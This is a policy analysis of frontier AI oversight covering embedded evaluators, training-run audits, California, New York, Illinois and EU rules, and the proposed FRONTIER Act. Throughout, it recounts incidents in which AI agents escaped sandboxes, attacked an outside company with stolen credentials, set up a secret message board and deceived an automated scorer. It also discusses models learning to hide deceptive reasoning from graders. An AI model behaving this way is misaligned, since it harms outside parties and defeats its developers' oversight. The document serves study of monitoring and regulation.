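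| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
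| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body or a government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body; a government if other safeguards fail |

The three priority areas correspond closely to what went wrong in 2026. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether it covers the important activity, whether it catches harmful behaviour and whether anyone acts on the alerts. Testing only the model, or even only the monitor, could not have revealed OpenAI's failure to act on its June alert. For security controls, evaluators would check whether agents can get around their restrictions. For alignment, they would test models for deception and cheating throughout development, and ask whether current training methods will still work on stronger models.

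The two assessments so far, METR's at Anthropic in March and the one by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI after the July attack, were much smaller than this. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved or look directly at data from the computing systems. Both assessments produced useful findings, so even limited access is worth having, but neither shows that evaluators could keep up with a large developer's work all year.

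Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators continuously, whether or not other companies do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed only general support.

### How much should evaluators see?

Companies worry that an evaluator who works in their offices will learn valuable secrets, including some unrelated to the assessment. A competitor could use a new training method after hearing it described in a few sentences. Companies also worry that an evaluator will discover something that damages their reputation or gets them into legal trouble.

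Some information, such as sensitive logs, is safer to share on-site than to send out, because an evaluator can read it on a company computer that does not allow bulk copying. Charnock and colleagues also suggest background checks, supervised work, separation from unrelated teams and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. These measures help to protect large files such as training data and weights, but they cannot stop an evaluator from remembering ideas. Companies will therefore have to accept some risk, as they already do with employees.

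Keeping evaluators independent is the harder problem. Those who spend all year in a company's offices may come to depend on its goodwill, and an organisation that needs access to the next model has a reason not to write a harsh report about the current one. Anthropic's rules address part of this by requiring that an external reviewing organisation have no financial interest in Anthropic and that its success should not depend entirely on continuing to work with AI companies. These rules exclude many of the people who know the subject best, because few organisations can do this work without the companies' cooperation.

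Charnock and colleagues would let the company remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether anything removed affects the conclusions. This may be the most important part of the proposal, because readers could then tell whether a report had been censored. But the arrangement still depends on a contract that the company can decline to renew. An evaluator with a legal right of access, such as the licensed verification bodies in some bills before Congress, would be in a stronger position.

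### Assessing the training run itself

Some safety researchers want outsiders to examine the whole training run, not only the finished model. They argue that earlier checkpoints may reveal something that is not visible in the final one.

The worry is that a model might secretly pursue its own goals. To escape detection in the final tests, it would have to be good at choosing when to misbehave, and its reasoning would have to be hard to understand. It probably would not develop both traits at once. While it was still learning to deceive its graders, it would make mistakes and write down some of its plans. With further training, it might no longer need to write them down. A developer that looked only at the final checkpoint would then see good behaviour and no suspicious reasoning.

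An assessment could go into three levels of detail:

- Evaluators test checkpoints from different points in the run. The developer can run their tests for them, but evaluators learn more if they can query the checkpoints themselves and follow up on odd results.
- They inspect what went into the training, including the tasks, the scoring and the model's attempts. This could show whether training actually rewarded deceptive behaviour or whether it appeared only in a special test.
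- They review the developer's decisions. If staff saw worrying behaviour, for example, the evaluators would want to know whether they corrected its cause or added training examples that made it less visible.

The last kind of review covers a risk that neither the developer's tests nor an inspection of the data would easily reveal. Repeated corrections can favour a model that still has a problem but no longer shows it, as Korbak and colleagues warned about the chain of thought. After many corrections, a clean result is weaker evidence that the model lacks the problem than it would be if the model had never shown it.

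Nobody has yet observed a frontier model that reliably hides its own long-term goals in this way, so the case for these assessments is based on a prediction. If a model learned to deceive without writing about it, earlier checkpoints would not help much. Companies also want to see good methods before they grant access, but evaluators need access to develop them. Evaluators could start with an old training run, whose secrets have lost much of their value, or with the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently.

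An assessment of the training run can take place during training, so it need not delay the release as a test of the finished model can. Testing earlier checkpoints is worth trying soon because it reveals little about the developer's methods. Fully inspecting the training data would reveal much more about them, and it is too early to know whether the results would justify that disclosure.

### How much are voluntary commitments worth?

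The main advantage of the voluntary approach is speed. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the same day it found the first signs of its breaches. It also published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A legislature could not have revised a law that quickly. It would also have had less information, because only the companies knew in detail how their monitoring worked and where it had failed. GovAI also credits the companies' policies with influencing the laws in California, New York and the EU.

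But a company can weaken its policy as quickly as it can improve it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises other people relied on when it dropped its pledge. He credited the company with announcing the change openly and in advance, but thought the change would make future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. In a follow-up post, he described the new policy as a plan of action and not a set of commitments. Anthropic did keep some procedural promises, such as regular reports and a yearly outside review, which covers whether the company follows its own procedures but not whether the results are safe.

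Voluntary commitments also leave out companies that do not keep them and companies that never make them, and the latter probably include those that most need outside pressure. Sixteen developers agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had found policies from only twelve.

Anthropic paused releases in November, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, so a company can pause without a binding pledge. But others cannot rely on a voluntary policy. A competitor deciding whether to slow down needs to know that Anthropic will not resume the following week, and a government needs to know what happens if the company's leadership or finances change. Embedded evaluators could quickly report that a company had broken a commitment, but they could not force the company to keep it.

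## What do the laws already passed require before release?

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU clearly requires a developer to monitor the training run itself. The three states require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and to tell a state office about the risks of using their own models in-house. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, and developers that sign its voluntary Code of Practice also agree to run tests during development. A developer may still have to monitor its training runs, but only if its own plan says so or, in the EU, if it has no other way to keep the risk acceptable.

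The three state laws follow a common template that began in California, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They define frontier models, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in almost the same words. Most of their duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that, counting their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

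| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When duties begin | When a company starts training a frontier model | Before a large developer develops a frontier model in the state | Before a large developer develops a frontier model in the state | During development, for companies that sign the Code |
| Must the developer monitor training? | Only if its own framework says so | Only if its own framework says so | Only if its own framework says so | Apparently no general duty |
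| Main duties before release | Publish and follow a framework; summarise internal-use risks | As in California, but the framework must go into detail | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | Assess and reduce risks, with light tests during development and a full assessment before release |
| Who receives confidential information | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
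| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

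### Does California's law reach training?

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) describes the law as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, four of which directly concern the period before release. The developer must describe how it protects unreleased model weights, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively" in-house. It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

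The clause on oversight is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring monitoring. A developer can hardly explain how a model might evade oversight without describing that oversight, so a serious framework would specify which activity the company logs and who reads the alerts. But the law does not explicitly require these details, and a developer could instead argue that its models are too weak to evade oversight or that its sandboxes would contain them.

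SB 53 also does not define "internal use." An employee who asks an unreleased model to write code is clearly using it, but it is less clear whether anyone is using a model that attempts tasks in reinforcement learning or attacks a practice target in a test such as ExploitGym. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, so a developer could argue that training and testing are development and that the clauses on internal use do not cover them. The state could reply that a model acting through tools on the company's network is in use, whatever the purpose, and that the framework must address catastrophic risk in general, including risk from development. The state's reading fits the law's purpose better, though the developer's is not absurd.

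The revenue test creates another gap. A well-funded start-up that trained a frontier model before selling anything would not need a framework. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's penalty clause names only large developers. This is odd for a law that covers danger before release, because a company's revenue depends mostly on what it has already released. California's Department of Technology could recommend a fix, since AGORA's copy of the law requires it to keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced" developers.

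### What the state learns about internal use

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. They can choose another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. In New York and Illinois, they can use a different schedule only if the state agrees.

The words "any assessment" let the developer decide how often to assess these risks and how thoroughly. A company that assessed nothing in a given quarter may have nothing to send. It cannot avoid assessments altogether, because its framework must say how it assesses these risks and it must follow that framework. The office gets only a summary, and SB 53 gives it no right to demand the full assessment or the logs behind it.

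A quarterly summary can also arrive after a model has been announced. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after it began using an early version in-house. A developer that reports every three months could start using such a model just after sending one summary and announce it well before the next was due.

It is also unclear what the office will do with the summaries of internal-use risk. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports and allows it to pass them on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but neither provision mentions the summaries. New York's law expressly lets its office share both incident reports and summaries.

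The public cannot read the summaries, because they are exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries. The legislature reasoned that disclosing such information could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a fair concern about details such as how a company screens its staff, but a less convincing reason to hide whether a company monitors its agents at all.

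Incident reports are due sooner. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so the victim of a break-in could report it without waiting for the developer. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

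SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. Amendments removed contractors from these protections, according to the Assembly's analysis. This matters for testing because outside firms such as Irregular run some cyber evaluations, and their staff may be the first to see a problem.

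### A promise compared with a standard

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a minimum standard for what the developer plans to do.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to log every training run in which a model can use tools, and to have a person look at each serious alert within an hour. Another promises to monitor its models "where appropriate". At both companies, an agent breaks out of its sandbox during training and nobody looks at the alert for two days. The first developer has broken its promise and may have to pay up to $1 million. The second has probably complied with the law, although its monitoring was no better.

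A company's lawyers will notice this and may advise it to promise less. SB 53 offers some protection. Journalists and researchers can read the frameworks and criticise the vague ones, and a developer that describes its practice misleadingly breaks the law even if it keeps its promises. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission. It could openly drop a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, and the state could then enforce only the weaker text.

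A monitoring standard set by law or by a regulator, by contrast, might require developers to log all runs in which a model can execute code, test their monitors every month with planted misbehaviour, and give on-call staff the power to stop a run. The state could then find a violation whatever the company had promised, so the developer in the example would gain no advantage from being vague.

A fixed standard could be wrong or soon out of date, given how much OpenAI changed its own monitoring after July 2026. Meeting the standard also might not prevent bad decisions, such as the one OpenAI's staff made when they let an evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. A standard that specifies a result, such as how quickly someone must be able to stop a run, would stay current longer than one that specifies a technique.

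The penalties are also small. For a company that barely qualifies as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of its yearly revenue, and for the biggest companies it is far less. The Assembly's analysis shows that the bill originally set the maximum at $10 million. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that fails to monitor a thousand runs has broken its framework once or a thousand times. Even so, the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation might hurt it more than the fines.

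### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced most of the original text with text from California's SB 53. The remaining differences mostly make New York's law stricter. For example, New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" the topic. New York would therefore have a stronger case against the vague developer in the example above.

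The 72 hours for reporting an incident start when the developer determines that one has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. This is better for monitoring than California's rule, under which the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. However, a company that hasn't read its alerts could still claim that it didn't know enough to believe an incident had happened.

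New York's amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) also forbids large developers to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. Illinois has a similar rule. This is the state provision most clearly tied to training, but the state would learn almost nothing about a training run from the statement. The developer has to give its name, addresses, main owners and contact people. In New York, it pays $1,000 for each day the filing is late.

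New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A model that a company trained and used only in California might therefore fall outside it until release. If staff in a New York office used the model, the state could probably argue that the company was operating it there.

New York's office can also make rules, including ones that require developers to report or publish more information. It could probably ask developers what share of their training runs they monitor and how fast they respond to alerts. It would have a weaker legal basis for ordering them to monitor, because the law mentions further reporting and publication but not further safeguards. California's office has no such general power. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the law's main definitions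 by rule, but the final version leaves those changes to the legislature.

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework and sent the state its summaries. The auditor must have access to technical experts, and neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

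The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read these documents on-site and can forbid copying. The auditor reports any important failures to comply and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

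If a company promised in its framework to monitor reinforcement learning, an auditor would have to check whether it had done so, and might look at old logs. Anthropic found its three breaches by going back over old test runs, so such a review could be useful even a year late. But the auditor checks compliance with the framework and the law, so a developer that had promised no monitoring would pass on that point, though the auditor could still criticise its internal controls. A yearly visit is also much less than the continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues recommend for embedded evaluators.

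In Illinois, the framework and audit requirements start in 2028, but the clause on internal-use summaries has no date of its own, so it probably applies from January 2027, when the law as a whole takes effect. Developers may therefore have to summarise their assessments for Illinois for a year before they have to publish a framework there. This should make little difference in practice, because they already need a framework in California. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law.

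### Europe's tests during development

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could harm people on a large scale. Delaney and colleagues explain that developers must assess and reduce the risks from developing and using these models, but that the Act does not explicitly state whether use inside the company counts. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information, getting access to a model and recalling it. Under Article 101, the Commission can also impose the fines shown in the table, which for a large company could be hundreds of times higher than California's.

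The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might influence expectations of developers worldwide.

Signatories agree to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They run light tests at "trigger points", which they define themselves. For example, a company might test its model each time the training computation doubles, and again before first giving the model access to the internet. If the results are worrying, the company must look more closely or carry out a full assessment. Whatever the results, it must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and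 decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

This goes further than the state laws, which do not require any test at a particular point in training. But a test would not catch an agent that attacked another company between two trigger points. The Code's rules for assessing risk require monitoring only once the model is on the market.

Other parts of the Code give developers good reasons to monitor earlier. Delaney and colleagues cite an appendix that requires signatories to protect against models that copy out their own weights or sabotage the company's work. According to the Code, the information that would explain a serious incident may also be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of it, so companies need to keep records beforehand. A signatory that did not log what its agents did in training would find it hard to meet either expectation, though neither amounts to a duty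 to watch each run as it happens.

The European AI Office receives more information than any of the state offices. Signatories to the voluntary code must give it their full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also describe how they have used the model, including whether it helped to develop, supervise or evaluate other models. But much of this is tied to the date the model goes on the market. The code also cannot settle whether the Act covers a model that is never released outside the company.

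The Code deals with near misses better than the state laws do. Signatories must reconsider their frameworks if a serious incident or near miss suggests that one of their models poses unacceptable risks, even if the incident involved a similar model from another company. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's competitors could have had to review their safeguards if they had signed the Code. The state laws don't require developers to respond to another company's incident.

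### What a good internal-use report contains

A legally required summary is of little use if it is empty. Delaney and colleagues' April 2026 guide proposes a reporting standard that would satisfy California, New York and the EU, and deliberately goes beyond what their laws require.

The guide builds each report around a safety case. The developer has to argue separately that its models will not cause serious harm on their own and that its staff will not cause it with the models' help. In both cases, the report covers means, motive and opportunity, the three factors METR used in its risk report on internal agents. The argument that a model lacks the means will weaken as models improve. Whether it lacks the opportunity depends on the company's monitoring and access controls, so the company needs to keep testing both.

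Under the guide, the developer's report should describe what the monitoring systems look for, how often they run and who reads the results. If an AI model does the monitoring, the report should give the share of known bad behaviour it detects and how often it raises false alarms. The developer should also report tests in which a model tries to defeat all the safeguards together. In some of these tests, the company uses models it has trained to commit sabotage and checks whether the monitors detect it.

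Suppose a developer tells the state that it monitors its agents and has found no serious problems. An official can do little with that. A far more useful report would include details like these invented ones: the monitor caught 45 of 50 planted sabotage attempts, raised 300 false alarms in the quarter, and did not cover one of the company's research clusters. The official could then ask about the five missed attempts and the unmonitored cluster.

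The guide also says when a developer should report. A model is in scope if it is riskier than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or comes from a new training method that makes its intentions harder to check. If the previous safety case no longer holds, the developer has 14 days to send an update. The developer should also make a new safety case after a serious and unexpected incident. The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that have added up.

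Reports should include the best arguments against the company's conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out. The guide recommends putting evidence on insider threats in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could exploit the details. Evidence about the models' own behaviour is more suitable for a public summary.

One recommendation is that developers report troubling behaviour by their models even if it did no harm, with a deliberately low bar for what to include. This would have been particularly relevant in 2026. By the end of June, OpenAI's agents had tried to attack an internal service, set up a secret message board and used other people's Hugging Face credentials. A quarterly report to this standard would have listed whatever OpenAI knew of these events, and compiling it might have led managers to understand the message board before July. The report would not have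 stopped the attack by itself, since officials would have had only days to read it.

The guide's test for acceptable risk is more doubtful. Under it, a developer should show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This makes sense for a single model. But each release raises the level of risk that the next model is compared with, so a series of models could each pass by adding only a little risk, and the last could be very dangerous. A regulator would also need some absolute limit on risk.

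### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reviews SB 53 a year after it passed and defends the idea behind it. It argues that lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence, which the state can check and use to write better laws later.

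California still has to work out much of the checking. Singer and colleagues treat some basic matters as choices for the state, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They think the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Several contributors are close to the subject, which gives the report expertise but means it is not an outside view. After working on it, one joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

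Outsiders cannot yet judge the law by its results. The internal-use summaries are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its yearly report on incidents until 2027. The report will contain only anonymised totals. If it shows few incidents, readers will not know whether the models behaved well, the companies failed to notice problems, or the events did not meet the law's definition of an incident.

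*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that California had no systematic way to find out whether companies complied and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quoted Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

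Supporters can reply that SB 53 was meant as a start. The advocacy group itself calls it a first step, and Singer and colleagues say that more legislation should follow. New York and Illinois have since passed stricter versions of it, and Illinois' audit requirement directly addresses the criticism. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and California has not adopted them.

The narrow definition of an incident has probably been the more serious weakness so far. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments limited some categories to events that cause harm. As a result, OpenAI may not have had to tell California about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic may not have had to report its three breaches. Both companies told the public anyway, within days of learning what had happened, but they chose what to say. California could close this gap by requiring developers to report any case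 in which a model gains unauthorised access to an outside computer, whether or not anybody is hurt.

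## What would the bills before the US Congress require?

None of the three main House bills on frontier AI from the summer of 2026 would directly require developers to monitor their training runs. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest, because licensed outside verifiers would review how the biggest developers watch for risk. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt work on a model in an emergency. Unlike California's law, it would treat the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

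Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. That date comes from the legislative record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring dates the bill to June in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but is probably referring to an earlier discussion draft of a wider bill, which Obernolte's office announced on 4 June in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

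### Three tiers of developer

The bill uses the same computing threshold as the states, 10^26 operations, and then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Report incidents; publish a report on each model at release; obey emergency orders |
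| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; summarise internal-use risks every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing review |

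These tests would cover some companies that California's test misses. In California, a company needs more than $500 million in revenue in one year to count as large. Under the bill, just over $50 million in three years is enough if the company has spent a billion dollars on AI. But a company that had no revenue and spent $3 billion on training would not need a framework, an auditor or a verifier, however capable its model was. Spending alone would be a better test for a law about danger before release.

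### What large developers would owe before release

A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, protects unreleased weights, and identifies and responds to incidents. The FRONTIER Act leaves out the clause in California's law that comes closest to requiring monitoring, which covers the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

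The bill may make up for this through regulation. Within 180 days, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which California's law lacks. The Under Secretary could probably require each framework to state which training runs the company logs and how quickly someone can stop a run, since the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from development. A promise to monitor "where appropriate" would then no longer be enough.

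The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but the section of the bill that requires developers to write a framework does not mention them. A court would probably read that section together with the part on minimum requirements.

The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk resemble California's, with some improvements. The bill requires a summary of "an assessment", which implies that the developer must make one, unlike California's wording, "any assessment". The developer would need the Under Secretary's agreement to use a different schedule, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. As in California, officials would see a summary and not the logs behind it.

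The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a new violation. A company that went 100 days without a required framework could owe $100 million, compared with perhaps $1 million in California. The bill's rules on honesty are weaker than California's. It penalises false statements in release reports, registration statements and the reports that the biggest developers send the government after a verifier's review, but it has no general ban on misleading statements about a company's safety practices.

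### Licensed verifiers

The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, would judge whether the framework and the company's practice were good enough. Its review would cover "risk-monitoring" and explicitly include internal use.

The bill does not define risk-monitoring, so a company could say it means keeping a list of risks up to date. But a verifier could hardly judge whether a company controls its agents without asking how it monitors them. The company must give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At OpenAI, a verifier could have read the June alert and asked why staff let the evaluation continue.

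At least every six months, the verifier must report to the government and the company at the same time. The company then has 14 days to describe its planned corrections, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether they are adequate. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to report it. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

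It is less clear whether the company must make the corrections. The government could fine it for refusing access or misdescribing its plans, but the bill sets no obvious penalty for saying truthfully that it will do nothing. The Under Secretary must write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could close this gap. Until then, the main pressure would come from publicity, because the company must publish a redacted version of each report within 30 days.

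The standard is also debatable. Under it, a company's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass, although most people would probably not want a private company to take that chance on their behalf. Different verifiers could also reach very different estimates of the same model's risks and benefits.

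Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law, because it can adapt as models and good practice change. OpenAI overhauled its monitoring in a few months, which supports his argument. Each verifier would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence and explain how it would keep them current.

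Developers choose and pay their verifiers, so they may look for a lenient one. The bill would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence if it had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice, which gives it a reason to put its criticism in writing. But people harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

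Verification would also start late. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the Under Secretary issued the first licence that July, the biggest developers could wait until July 2028 to hire a verifier.

### When the government could stop a training run

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is the only part of the bill that clearly lets the government stop a training run.

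The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency, the Secretary could issue the order before giving the company that chance. If the company received the order on 1 March, it would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary had issued a final one. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed.

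An order would normally also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The penalty for violations would be up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

These powers would have been far too slow for the July attack, in which the agents spread within hours. They are more useful against a company that knows about a danger and refuses to stop. Even then, the Secretary would have to show a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones.

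Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would make the high threshold matter more, because officials could not use another law if they could not meet it.

### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. A summary from Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. A state could argue that duties it had already imposed were not "new", but the summary makes that reading harder to defend.

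As introduced, the bill sets no later date for preemption to begin, so the states would presumably have to stop enforcing their laws as soon as it passed. Developers would then have a year to publish a federal framework, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to report incidents. For several months, a company might not have to report an incident to anyone under either the state laws or the bill.

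The ban on state rules also protects developers that the federal duties do not cover, because it applies to anyone who builds an AI model, even one trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. If a small model turned out to be very good at designing weapons, the bill would require nothing of its developer, and a state could not require the developer to disclose the risk or hire an auditor.

A state might still be able to require monitoring. A law requiring developers to log and review their training runs, but not to disclose anything, would fall outside the three areas on a literal reading. A court could disagree, because another clause protects state rules on the use of AI only if they place no substantive duties on developers over training. If it did, California could not fix the weaknesses in its own law.

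In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June discussion draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws. That draft would have preempted state rules for three years. The July bill would preempt them on a limited set of subjects, with no end date.

Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November, she published an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one and displace only the weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would probably replace California's 15-day deadline, while California's clause on models that evade oversight might survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the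 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still not public.

### The July attack under the FRONTIER Act

In a press release from Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican cosponsors, presented it as an answer to the July escape. Even if the bill had been fully in force by then, it might not have made OpenAI report the attack.

The research model behind most of the attack was probably a frontier model under the bill. OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret, but the model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading public models. The bill's definition is in the past tense, as in California, so a lawyer could argue that a model still in training does not yet count. But the bill treats reinforcement learning as an addition to a model that already exists, so a checkpoint should qualify once it has passed 10^26 operations, though it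 would not qualify before then.

OpenAI could also argue that the model did not meet the bill's requirement of being "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". That argument looks weak for a model that a national company uses to develop its products, and weaker still once the model's agents have broken into another company over the internet. In any case, customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran nearly all the other agents.

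**Did OpenAI lose control?** This is the most doubtful step, because the bill counts "loss of control" as an incident without defining it. The agents attacked an outside company without OpenAI's knowledge, which in ordinary English is a loss of control. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that a developer loses control only when it can no longer stop the model, and that these agents were still running on the company's computers, where staff could have shut them down at any moment.

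The broader reading is more convincing. A developer that does not know what its agents are doing cannot decide to stop them, and a definition limited to models that nobody can switch off would trigger reports only when it was too late to act on them. But a company facing fines would have a strong reason to argue for the narrower reading, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no clear power to settle the matter by regulation.

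The bill also counts a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, except in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion probably does not apply. The deception category is still a poor fit. The agents' deception was aimed mainly at an automated scorer, which a court might not consider part of OpenAI's monitoring. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, which would be hard to prove. The exclusion does not cover loss of control, so that category could apply even though the attack began in a test.

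The other two categories do not fit, because there is no sign that the agents accessed a frontier model's weights, and the harm was far below the catastrophic level.

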